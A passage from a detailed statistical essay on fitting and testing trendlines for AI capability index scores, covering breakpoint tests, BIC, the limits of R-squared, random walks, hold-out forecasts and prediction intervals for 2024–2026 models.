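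The new critical values are much higher. With plenty of data and one coefficient that might change, the 5% critical value for a date fixed in advance is 3.84. Andrews (2003), in a correction published under the same title, puts it at 8.68 for a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. If two coefficients might change, the critical value for k × F rises from 5.99 to 11.72. By chance, the statistic would exceed 8.68 at a date fixed in advance only about once in 300 tries, but it would do so somewhere in the search once in 20 tries.

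There may also be more than one break. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for counting them. The analyst searches for one break and, if it is significant, splits the data there and searches each part again, using critical values that allow for the repeated searching. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, notes that searching for a single break in a series with two will tend to find one of them. AI scores could well have two breaks, given the flat year after GPT-4.

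These methods come from economics, where a series may have hundreds of observations, and they are not well suited to AI trendlines. Andrews's critical values assume that the explanatory variable has no trend, but here that variable is the release date, which increases steadily. The correct critical value for a bend in a trendline could therefore be higher or lower. Small samples are a bigger problem. Hansen tested a model of US growth for a break, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, and got a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a statistic that large should occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But when Hansen simulated many series with no break and ran the same search on each, about 10% produced a statistic that large. Hansen's data covered about 200 quarters, whereas AI trendlines often have about 20 models.

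Simulation is also the sensible way to test for a breakpoint in AI scores. An analyst can take the single fitted line, add random scatter of the right size, run the full breakpoint search on the simulated scores, and repeat this a few thousand times. The share of runs with an F at least as large as the real one is a p-value that accounts for the search, the trend and the small sample.

No version of the search finds recent breaks well. In the September table, 18 models beat every earlier release of either kind. Leaving out the first and last 15% of them removes about three models from each end. The search therefore can't place a break later than March 2026, though forecasters usually care most about the period after that.

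### Epoch AI's December 2025 breakpoint

Many analysts avoid significance tests and compare descriptions with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and charges for complexity:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n

where p is the number of parameters and the lower BIC wins. A single line has two parameters. A break where the two lines meet adds two more, the change of slope and the date, and so raises the penalty by 2 ln n. A break with a jump adds three. With 17 models, ln n is 2.83, and a break where the lines meet has to cut the RSS by at least 28% to pay for itself. Kejriwal traces the use of BIC for counting breaks to Yao in 1988, and notes that Liu and colleagues proposed a heavier penalty in 1997 for data whose errors don't follow a bell curve.

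In December 2025, Epoch AI applied this to 149 models released over four years, of which 17 had set a record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two lines that met at that date, then kept the date with the lowest RSS, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. Adding the break lowered the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which corresponds to odds of about six to one in favour of a break if a trend with a break and one without were considered equally likely beforehand. In METR's series, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

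Epoch AI then resampled the data at random, with some models repeated and others missing, and refitted the lines each time. In about 80% of 2,000 samples of the record-setters, the fit with a break had a lower BIC than the single line. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The data therefore support some acceleration, but they leave its size very uncertain, and the date could be off by a year.

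The evidence for a break is weaker by Andrews's critical values than the BIC suggests. The F statistic for the change of slope is about 10, more than twice the critical value of 4.6 that applies when the break date is known in advance. But Epoch AI searched for the date, leaving out only a tenth of the period at each end, and the large-sample critical value for such a search is 9.1. The F statistic is only slightly above that, and the 9.1 doesn't account for having only 17 models.

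BIC can also rank only the descriptions that somebody fits. Epoch AI compared its bent line with a straight one, but left smooth exponential growth for later and did not include a break with a jump. Fitting a break with a jump to the same 17 scores gives a rather different result.

| Description | Parameters | RSS | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One line | 2 | 237 | 50.4 |
| Two lines that meet | 4 | 138 | 47.0 |
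| Two lines with a jump | 5 | 87 | 41.9 |

The best-fitting jump is a drop between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The slope is 14.6 points a year before the drop and 16.0 after it. On this reading, progress was already fast from late 2021 to GPT-4, stalled for a year and then resumed at nearly its old pace, so the "8 points a year" is an average of the fast stretch and the stall.

The stall is not established, because it depends on four models from before GPT-4 with very uncertain scores. The 90% interval for one of them, Megatron-Turing NLG, is 33 points wide, and Epoch AI urges caution about anything before 2023. Still, the fit with the lowest BIC shows barely any acceleration, so the December result is weaker support for a near-doubling than it first appears.

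### How soon a new break would show

Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster, so they knew the true breakpoint. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, estimated the capabilities from those scores and searched for a breakpoint. The method flagged an acceleration if the slope ratio passed a threshold.

With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all the models sped up. Detection took longer when only a quarter of them did. Noise had the largest effect, with an eightfold increase making detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

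The method's weakness is that it often raises false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%, because false alarms would outnumber true ones by three to two. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

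Real data may also arrive more slowly than this suggests. One of the simulated setups had about 60 new models a year, and the method picked out the frontier from those. In the September table, reasoning models set a new record about once every 50 days, so three months adds about two points for measuring a new slope.

On real scores up to November 2025, the method put a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95. The threshold was 2, so the method would not have flagged the now widely discussed acceleration. Adding older models lowered the ratio to about 1.7. Epoch AI's December analysis used the same approach on largely the same scores, so this result does not independently confirm it.

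### What changed in 2024

The most popular explanation for the acceleration is reasoning models. On the three measures that accelerated in its April 2026 report, Epoch AI got the best predictions by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models had a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep. But Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a label for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers let models use more computing power while answering (inference compute), used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and trained models to write out their working before answering. Because these changes came so close together, a line fitted to release dates can't separate their effects.

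If the fitted breakpoint date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration. The breakpoint from the December analysis comes five months before o1-preview's launch on 12 September 2024, and even the end of its 90% interval, 19 August, falls before that launch. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, is already on the steeper line.

The date is probably not reliable enough for that. Moving the breakpoint fitted to Epoch AI's December data to 12 September raises the RSS from 138 to 159. A single line has an RSS of 237, so the later date keeps about four fifths of the improvement over it. One of the scores behind the early date also looks wrong. The December data have a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. Epoch AI's September data have two, a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The December data seem to list the better version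 under the earlier date, although correcting this only moves the fitted break to mid-May.

Requiring the two lines to meet matters more. If the first reasoning models brought a sudden jump, a second line that has to meet the first must start climbing early to reach them. The 18 overall record-setters in the September table, which start with GPT-4, show how large this effect can be. If the lines have to meet, the best break date is any date from GPT-4's release to 29 February 2024. If they are free to jump, the best break falls between Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June and o1-mini on 12 September, with a jump of about eight points. The version with the jump also has a lower BIC, 15.7 against 21.3.

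That fits the reasoning explanation well, but not completely. The nine non-reasoning models after GPT-4 improved by 10.8 points a year, and the first four of them came out before any reasoning model. Progress had therefore sped up, or restarted, by the spring of 2024. One possible cause is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which developers could have begun using more heavily before they released models that reason at length. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers publish little about how they train their models.

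The other main possible explanation is measurement. If Lewis is right that the choice of benchmarks could have produced the breaks in both the ECI and METR's series, the underlying pace may not have changed at all. The two breaks are six months apart, and the acceleration is 85% in one series and 40% in the other. This mismatch doesn't settle whether the acceleration is real, because neither a real acceleration nor a shared artefact would have to produce identical breaks. But it does make METR's series weaker evidence for the date or size of the break in the ECI.

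It seems unlikely that AI speeding up AI research caused the 2024 acceleration. Matheus Popst points out in an Alignment Forum comment that the acceleration began at least 18 months before coding models gave researchers much help.

A fitted slope doesn't show how long it will last, so the cause matters. Popst suggests that the acceleration may be temporary, because developers are scaling up methods that needed little extra computing power only while they were small. Suppose a developer spends 1% as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on the rest of training, and multiplies it by ten every year. After two years the two are equal, and reinforcement learning can't keep growing tenfold unless total computing power grows nearly as fast. If it can't, and reinforcement learning was driving the steeper slope, the slope should flatten. There was no sign of flattening by June 2026, when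 the last two models in the September table were both slightly above the post-break line.

The other explanations lead to different expectations. If 2024 was mostly a recovery from a stall, the steep slope is older than reasoning models and doesn't depend on any one method, so it is safer to extend. If the bend comes from the choice of benchmarks, the index could keep rising at 14 points a year as long as people keep writing similar benchmarks. A change in the mix could then bend the line again even if AI progress continued at the same pace.

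## What a high R-squared shows and what it does not

The post-break line passes close to the scores of all thirteen of its models. Analysts usually report this kind of fit as R-squared (R²), the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. R² is 0 if the best line is flat and 1 if the line passes through every point. The post-break line has an R² of 0.98, but a forecaster can learn little from that value about whether future models will also score close to the line.

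### Calculating R-squared

The formula is

R² = 1 − RSS/TSS

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals, as before, and TSS is the total sum of squares: the squared differences between each score and the average score, added up. TSS is the squared error of someone who ignores release dates and guesses the average every time. Adjusted R² makes a small correction for the line's two coefficients:

adjusted R² = 1 − [RSS/(n − 2)] / [TSS/(n − 1)]

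These are the results for the two lines in Epoch AI's September table.

| | Reasoning | Non-reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 13 | 10 |
| TSS | 696.3 | 156.4 |
| RSS | 14.7 | 33.1 |
| R² | 0.979 | 0.788 |
| Adjusted R² | 0.977 | 0.762 |
| Residual standard deviation, points | 1.16 | 2.03 |

The residual standard deviation is the square root of RSS/(n − 2), and is roughly the size of a typical miss. For reasoning models, it equals about a month of progress at the current slope. The largest miss was GPT-5 Pro, which scored 2.2 points below the line. The record for reasoning models therefore rose at a nearly steady pace between September 2024 and June 2026.

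The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in his 2015 lecture notes for Carnegie Mellon University that he has never found a situation where R² helped at all. This seems about right for trendlines. The residual standard deviation is calculated from the same residual sum of squares as R², but it is in points, so a forecaster can judge whether it is small enough to be useful.

### Why trendlines get high values

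If the scatter stays the same, a steeper line or a longer series has a higher R². The Carnegie Mellon University notes give the underlying formula:

R² = b²V / (b²V + σ²)

where b is the true slope, V is the variance of the release dates and σ is the standard deviation of the scatter.

The difference in slope explains much of the gap in R² between the two lines above. If we keep the non-reasoning models' dates and residuals but make their line as steep as the reasoning line, its R² rises from 0.79 to 0.95, even though its errors are no smaller.

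R² depends just as much on the span of dates. If releases were spread evenly over the period, with the reasoning line's slope and scatter, R² would be about 0.44 over three months, 0.76 over six months, 0.93 over a year and 0.995 over four years. In a simulation by the University of Virginia Library, narrowing the range of the horizontal variable cut R² from 0.94 to 0.15, although the average squared error stayed the same.

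Using only record-setters raises R² further, because it removes every model that fell short of the record. Anthropic released six Claude Opus models, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8, during the period the reasoning line covers, and none set a record. Adding them to the thirteen record-setters lowers R² from 0.98 to 0.91 and nearly doubles the residual standard deviation, to 2.2 points. The slope changes much less, from 14.2 to 13.4 points a year.

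Record scores also can't fall, and a list of numbers in rising order tends to look like a straight line whatever produced it. Thirteen random numbers from a bell curve, left in random order, have an average R² of only 0.08 against the positions 1 to 13. If they are sorted from lowest to highest, the lowest is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, the next is 1.16 below, and so on up to 1.67 above. Thirteen numbers at those average values have an R² of 0.98. A single sorted random draw would usually fit a little less well.

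The release dates add very little to the reasoning line's R². Replacing them with the numbers 1 to 13 lowers it only from 0.979 to 0.975. The progress is still real, since the record rose by 26 points, far more than any plausible error in the scores. But we should expect a high R² from almost any series of records that rises by modest steps.

A fit to only a few points can also produce a high R². Any two scores lie exactly on a line, and three rising scores equally spaced in time can't have an R² below 0.75. Errors in neighbouring models' scores are probably also related, since models released close together are scored on many of the same tests. An error that raises several of those scores by a similar amount can leave them on a smooth line that is too high.

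Comparing the R² of an ECI trendline with that of a time-horizon trendline is therefore not very informative, also because R² depends on the scale used. The invented horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours have an R² of 1 on a logarithmic axis and 0.87 on a linear one.

### Other shapes fit nearly as well

A straight line can have a very high R² even if progress is not linear. Suppose a score rises smoothly, with its pace increasing from 10 to 20 points a year over two years, and we measure it every three months without error. A line fitted to the nine scores has an R² of 0.99, but a year after the last measurement it is 9 points too low.

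In the September table, a single line through all 23 models has an R² of 0.90, although the Chow test overwhelmingly rejected it in favour of separate lines. The separate line for non-reasoning models has a lower R², 0.79, mainly because the single line covers a much larger range of scores.

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets to show why people should plot their data. All four have the same fitted line and an R² of 0.67. One is an ordinary noisy trend, one is a smooth curve, and one is an exact line with one outlier. In the last, ten of the eleven points have the same x-value, so the remaining point alone determines the slope. The statistics software company GraphPad notes that the residual standard deviation and the uncertainty of the slope are also identical in all four, so reporting them wouldn't have distinguished the data sets either.

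The non-reasoning series is a milder case of that last data set, because its slope depends heavily on GPT-4. Leaving GPT-4 out raises R² from 0.79 to 0.99, so an analyst choosing between fits by R² would leave it out. The resulting line, extended to June 2026, is still more than 11 points too low for Claude Fable 5.

The data from the thirteen reasoning models don't show whether their trend is straight or curved either. The table compares the straight line with the best-fitting quadratic curve, which bends slightly upwards, and with a curve that bends downwards by the same amount.

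| Curve | R² | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bends upwards | 0.981 | 172.1 | 191.3 |
| Straight | 0.979 | 169.9 | 184.1 |
| Bends downwards | 0.973 | 167.7 | 176.9 |

Over the fitted dates, the two bent curves are never more than about 1.4 points apart. By the end of 2027 they are 14 points apart, which is a year of progress at the current slope. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the pace rose from 11.8 to 16.4 points a year on the curve that bends upward and fell from 16.5 to 12.0 on the one that bends downward.

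The upward curve has the highest R² partly because it has an extra coefficient. Adjusted R², which accounts for the number of coefficients, is 0.977 for both the curve and the straight line. In April, Epoch AI compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and ranked them by how well they predicted later scores. Several accelerating curves did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

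### Random walks

Scores can also rise without a fixed line to return to. In a random walk with drift, each score equals the previous one plus an average gain plus a random amount, which may be negative. If models scatter around a fixed line, GPT-5 Pro's shortfall of 2.2 points has no effect on later models. In a random walk, later models start from the lower level, so on average they score 2.2 points below where they would otherwise have been.

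Straight lines fit random walks misleadingly well. *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) found that a random walk with no drift has an R² of about 0.44 when regressed on time, however long the series. *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* (Stock and Watson, 1988) simulated 1,000 such random walks of 150 observations each. The median R² was 0.42, and a standard test wrongly found a trend in 91% of them.

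Adding drift to a random walk pushes R² much higher. If the walk had the same average pace as the thirteen reasoning models, and its gains varied as much as theirs, a line fitted to it would typically have an R² of about 0.96. The observed 0.98 is therefore poor evidence that the models follow a fixed line.

The residuals are more informative. The Durbin–Watson statistic compares each residual with the one before it:

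d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ²

where eₜ is the residual of the t-th model. If successive residuals are unrelated, d is around 2. In a random walk, a model above the line usually comes after another model above the line, so the differences are small and d is lower. For thirteen evenly spaced scores it would be around 1. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, showed that standard F tests are inadequate for telling a trend from a random walk, but that d is valuable.

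For the reasoning models, d is 1.90, which favours a fixed line. I would not rely heavily on this with thirteen models, though, because errors in the scores also push d towards 2 and could hide a slow drift.

Around a fixed line with a known slope, a forecast for next year is about as uncertain as one for next month, but in a random walk the uncertainty keeps growing because the random steps add up. Stock and Watson fitted one line to the growth of US output per person in the 1950s and another to its growth in the 1960s, then extended both to 1987. The two forecasts differed widely from each other and from the actual figure, and their error bands were also unreliable.

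### What causes the rise

Unrelated random walks can also seem to explain one another. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 observations long, and fitted a line to each pair. A standard test wrongly found a relationship in about three quarters of the pairs. When they used five unrelated walks to explain a sixth, the average adjusted R² was 0.59.

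They also cite a regression of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on certain kinds of spending and the money supply. Its adjusted R² was 0.99, but d was only 0.59. When the regression used yearly changes instead of levels, adjusted R² fell to −0.03 (it can be negative because it is corrected for extra coefficients).

Release dates stand in for the computing power, money and research that improve AI models, all of which have grown over the same period. R² can't separate these causes. It can't even show which way causation runs, because it would be the same if we predicted release dates from scores. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that whatever drives progress will keep growing as it has, and needs evidence about those causes to support that assumption.

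### How close the next model will be

The R² of 0.98 mostly reflects the 26-point rise over the whole period, so it does not show that the line can predict the next score precisely. The forecaster already knows the latest record and only the next gain is uncertain. The thirteen models gained an average of 2.2 points from one record to the next, so a typical residual of 1.2 points is more than half the average gain. The number of days since the previous record accounts for only 8% of the variation in the size of the gains.

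The calculation of R² also treats every score as exact. Epoch AI's prediction interval allows for errors in the scores by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the ECI, then adding the scatter of models around each line. For a new model released on 9 June 2026, the 90% interval runs from 158.9 to 166.9, a width of 8 points. An interval based only on the scatter of the published scores would be about 4.6 points wide, but R² would be the same.

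### What to report beside R-squared

A plot of the residuals in date order is the most useful addition, and it takes a minute to make. The table below shows the sign of each residual (+ means the model is above the line) and three other checks. Slopes are in points per year.

| | Reasoning | Non-reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residuals in date order | − + − + − − − − + − + + + | + − − − − − + + + + |
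| Durbin–Watson d | 1.90 | 1.19 |
| Slope, with 90% interval | 14.2 (13.1–15.3) | 6.4 (4.2–8.6) |
| Slope after dropping any one model | 13.8–14.6 | 5.8–10.8 |

The non-reasoning line is too low for GPT-4, too high for the next five models and too low for the last four. That pattern suggests a curve or a break. A runs test counts the unbroken stretches of errors with the same sign, and this line has three. If five positive and five negative errors came in random order, three or fewer stretches would occur only 4% of the time.

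The Durbin–Watson test does not detect this. The statistic d is 1.19, and for ten data points the usual tables treat values between 0.88 and 1.32 as inconclusive. It would be much lower without the large drop in the residual between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which contributes 34 of the 39 in the numerator, the sum of squared changes between consecutive residuals. This is a good reason to look at the plot as well as the statistic.

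The slope intervals in the table assume that residuals are unrelated to one another. If we treat the reasoning scores as a random walk with drift, the estimated pace is 14.9 points a year and the 90% interval runs from 8.6 to 21.1, more than five times as wide as the table's. The d of 1.90 suggests that this interval is too wide, but the table's is probably too narrow. *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors* (Canjels and Watson, 1994) develops intervals for cases in between, where it is uncertain how strongly successive errors are related.

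Dropping each model in turn shows whether the slope depends on one score. The slope for reasoning models barely changes, which is better evidence for that slope than its R². The slope for non-reasoning models is stable unless GPT-4 is dropped. Epoch AI used a similar check in April, dropping observations to see whether a different curve would fit best.

All of these checks use the same models used to fit the line. An analyst should therefore also report the hold-out error, which is how far the line misses models left out of the fit.

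## Testing a fitted line on models released after the fit

In a hold-out test, the forecaster fits the line to models released by some date, extends it, and measures how far later models fall from it. The most convincing test is to publish the line and wait for new models. A quicker one is to pick a past date, fit the line only to models released by then, and compare it with the models released since.

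### Fixing the forecast in advance

A forecaster who can adjust the line after seeing the new score can usually find a reason why it was nearly right. The line, the models behind it, the version of the scores and the date should all be on record first. For the thirteen reasoning models in Epoch AI's September table, the line is

score = 137.30 + 0.03883 × days since 12 September 2024

Epoch AI took the scores on 1 September 2026, so any record-setter released after that is a fair test.

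The forecaster also has to specify whether the number predicts the current record or the score of a new record-setter. The line describes record-setters on their release dates. Between releases the record stays flat while the line keeps rising, so the record averaged 1.1 points below the line between September 2024 and June 2026. By 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had held the record for twelve weeks, and the record was 2.7 points below the line. A forecast of the record on 1 September should therefore be lower than a forecast of the score of a new record-setter released that day.

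Test conditions can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills in unfamiliar environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, scored 99.9% on this benchmark when it ran inside OpenAI's own software. The same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. Anyone forecasting a single benchmark needs to say in advance which test conditions would count.

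The usual error measure is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √[Σ(score − prediction)² / m]

where m is the number of later models. It is in the same units as the scores, and one large miss raises it more than several small ones. The plain average of the errors, with their signs, is worth reporting beside it because it shows whether the line was mostly too high or too low. For time horizons, both should use logarithms, as the fit does.

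The forecaster should also set how far ahead to test the line, because it can predict well over two months and badly over two years. An RMSE means little without a baseline to compare it with. One simple baseline is a forecast that the record won't change. Another extends the latest record at the average pace so far, which is the natural forecast if scores follow a random walk with drift.

### How the two lines did

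The non-reasoning line clearly failed to predict Claude Fable 5's score, which was 19 points above the line. An ordinary 90% prediction interval for that model's release date runs from 137.9 to 149.5, so the score was 13 points above the top of the interval.

The first reasoning model did not make the failure obvious. OpenAI's o1-mini was 4 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024, still inside Epoch AI's 90% interval. Three months later o1 was 8 points above the line and well outside the interval. (Nobody could have drawn exactly this line at the time, because Epoch AI fitted it partly to non-reasoning models from the following months.)

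A forecaster who fitted the reasoning line in August 2025 to the six record-setters up to GPT-5 would have found a slope of 14.0 points a year, almost the same as the 14.2 for all thirteen. Extended over the next ten months, that line gives these predictions.

| Model | Days after GPT-5 | Predicted | Score | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 152.62 | 150.29 | −2.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | 154.24 | 153.06 | −1.18 |
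| GPT-5.2 Pro | 126 | 155.12 | 155.07 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 182 | 157.28 | 156.22 | −1.06 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 210 | 158.35 | 158.55 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 259 | 160.24 | 161.71 | +1.47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 306 | 162.05 | 162.48 | +0.43 |

The RMSE is 1.2 points, and GPT-5 Pro accounts for just over half of the squared error. The errors don't grow with time, even though the time from GPT-5's release to that of the last predicted model is almost as long as the period covered by the fit.

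Other forecasts from the same date put that number in context.

| Forecast made in August 2025 | RMSE, points |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5's score plus the average pace since o1-mini | 1.1 |
| Line through the six reasoning models | 1.2 |
| One line through every overall record-setter since GPT-4 | 3.0 |
| No change from GPT-5 | 7.9 |
| Non-reasoning line | 15.5 |

Separating the reasoning models clearly helped, since a single line through all the data was too low for all seven models and missed by 3 points. But fitting a line to the reasoning models did no better than drawing a line from the first of them to the last and extending it. The test is therefore good evidence that the pace was steady, but it provides no evidence that scores return to a fixed line after a miss.

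Someone forecasting in August 2025 would have had a harder time, because the table uses scores from September 2026, which draw on a year of extra benchmark results. Revisions to scores can be larger than the errors in the test. ProPakistani reported GPT-5.5 Pro at 160 in June, and by September it was at 161.7. Smol AI reported a first score of 159 for Claude Opus 5, which was at 161.6 less than six weeks after its release. Scores can also fall. Gemini 3 Pro's went from 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153.1.

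With only six reasoning models out, the forecaster would also have had to decide that the older models no longer mattered. The 90% interval for the slope at that point ran from 10.8 to 17.3 points a year. That is too wide to expect a miss as small as half a point after ten months, so the line was right partly by luck.

### Moving the cutoff

The results depend a good deal on the August 2025 cutoff. Waiting two months and including GPT-5 Pro would have lowered the slope to 12.7 and raised the RMSE for the remaining six models to 1.9. Expanding-window cross-validation addresses this by repeating the test with successive cutoffs. The analyst fits the line to an initial set of models, predicts the later ones, adds the next model to the fit and predicts again, and so on, then averages the errors.

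The next table does this for the reasoning line, counting only the models released within six months of each cutoff.

| Last model in the fit | Slope, points a year | Later models | RMSE | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 14.0 | 4 | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 12.7 | 4 | 1.1 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.6 | 4 | 2.0 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 13.1 | 4 | 1.8 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 13.1 | 3 | 2.0 | +1.9 |

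The average RMSE is 1.6 points, a third higher than in the single test. GPT-5 Pro's low score kept the slope down for months, so each of the last four fitted lines predicted scores that were too low on average. The forecast that extends the latest record at the average pace also has an RMSE of 1.6 points, compared with 5.2 for the no-change forecast.

The ranking is less decisive over shorter periods. When each forecast covers only the next record-setter, the line's RMSE is 1.4 and the no-change forecast's is 2.0. A new record often comes so soon after the last one that assuming no progress isn't a bad guess. A forecaster who wants to show that a line is useful should test it over at least several months.

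These five rows are much less informative than five independent tests, because GPT-5.5 Pro appears in three of them and raises the error each time.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI used the same method to test which shape of trend predicts best. The report covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a programming test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code.

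Three of the eight candidates used straight lines: the single line, the line with an optional breakpoint, and the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The candidates were fitted to the logarithms of METR's horizons, so an exponential means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

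The first cutoff was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2025 for WeirdML V2, so that every curve had at least four or five points to fit. Epoch AI measured the error for the next point and for all points within three, six, nine and twelve months. It chose six months as the main horizon beforehand, so it could not later pick one that suited a favoured curve.

The separate lines had the lowest errors on every measure except WeirdML V2, where a single line did best. To test how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time and kept as a candidate any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the trials.

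Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with different lists of models, including one restricted to the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In another version, it calculated errors day by day so that periods with many releases wouldn't count for more. Its broad conclusions held in every version, so the record-setter rule alone is unlikely to have produced the result.

The comparison has a few weaknesses as a forecasting test. Epoch AI restricted all five smooth curves so that they could only speed up, so a gradual slowdown would have shown up only as a flatter line or a breakpoint. The winning description also relies on hindsight, because there were no reasoning models at the first ECI cutoff and nobody forecasting then could have known to give them their own line. Six months is also a short horizon for choosing between shapes that differ mainly after a year or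 two.

The errors are also calculated from the scores as they stood in 2026, and many of the tests include the same late models. Epoch AI calls its check on the rankings approximate and not a formal statistical test. The comparison supports treating reasoning models separately when forecasting a few months ahead. It gives much less reason to prefer a straight line to a gently accelerating curve, since several such curves also predicted well.

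### How wide the interval should be

A prediction without a range can't fail cleanly, because there is no agreed size for a miss that counts. The standard interval for one new model is

prediction ± t* × s × √[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²]

where s is the residual standard deviation, x is the new model's release date and x̄ is the average date in the fit. The multiplier t* depends on the number of models and on the probability the interval should cover. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the new model's own scatter around the line. The other two terms are the leverage formula again, and they stand for uncertainty about the line's height and slope. The last one grows as the forecast moves further from the fitted dates.

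For a model released on 9 November 2026, the reasoning line gives 167.9. The residual standard deviation is 1.16, t* is 1.80 for thirteen models and a 90% interval, and the terms under the square root add up to 1.48. The half-width is therefore 1.80 × 1.16 × √1.48, or 2.5 points, so the interval runs from 165.4 to 170.4.

Unlike this formula, Epoch AI's interval allows for errors in the thirteen scores. Each of its 500 resampled versions of the index has its own line, with intercept a_d, slope b_d and residual standard deviation s_d. The probability that a model released at time t scores no more than y is the average over all of them:

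P(score ≤ y) = (1/500) Σ F((y − a_d − b_d t)/s_d)

where F is the cumulative Student t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, for the number of models in that fit. Epoch AI takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the result. For 9 November these are 164.4 and 173.9, so the interval is almost twice as wide as the standard one.

The interval is also lopsided, reaching 6.0 points above the line but only 3.5 below. At the start of the series, in September 2024, it extends further below the line than above. This would happen if the resampled lines tended to be steeper than the central line, starting lower and ending higher.

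Epoch AI's interval is probably too wide for judging whether a new model is off the trend. If the index exaggerates differences near the top of the scale, for example, the line and the new model's score would both be too high, and much of the error would cancel when the analyst compares them on the same version of the index. The standard interval is probably too narrow, because the scatter of thirteen older models understates the errors that a new model's score can have. Both intervals assume that the trend continues and that the new model sets a record.

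The test includes only released models, so a model that a company decides not to release can't set a record, however capable it is. Live Science reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

Two models set overall records in the ten weeks after the September fit. The line here is still fitted to the thirteen earlier models.

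| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release date | 3 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Score | 169 | 174 |
| Line | 165.3 | 167.9 |
| Miss | +3.7 | +6.1 |
| Standard 90% interval | 162.9–167.7 | 165.4–170.4 |
| Epoch AI's 90% interval | 162.0–170.8 | 164.4–173.9 |

Both models score above the standard interval. GPT-6 Astra is inside Epoch AI's interval, and Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is right at that interval's upper edge of 173.9. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores in whole numbers, so Claude Fable 5.2's unrounded score could be anything from 173.5 to 174.5, which is either inside or outside the interval.

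The index also changed between the fit and the test. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating the scores, with better-justified uncertainty ranges. Bogaart and colleagues say the new method hasn't notably changed any frontier model's score. For models stronger than GPT-4, scores moved by about 1 point on average. A shift of that size could put Claude Fable 5.2 clearly inside or clearly outside Epoch AI's interval, but it couldn't explain a 6-point miss. The proper comparison would refit the line to the same thirteen models using their scores on the new version of the index.

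Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, discusses how the new version treats perfect scores, which could matter more for the strongest models. The S-shaped curve behind the index reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so a perfect score has to be counted as something slightly lower. If the curve's steepness is 1, counting it as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while counting it as 99.9% puts the model 6.9 units above. Results on harder benchmarks limit the effect, but better models have more perfect scores, so the value chosen could change the gap between the newest models and the old line.

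Bogaart and colleagues conclude that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. They say that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but that this score is "just one data point". Adding GPT-6 Astra to the fit, while ignoring the change of version, raises the slope to 15.0 and the prediction for 9 November to 169.0, which makes the gap between the score and the prediction about a point smaller.

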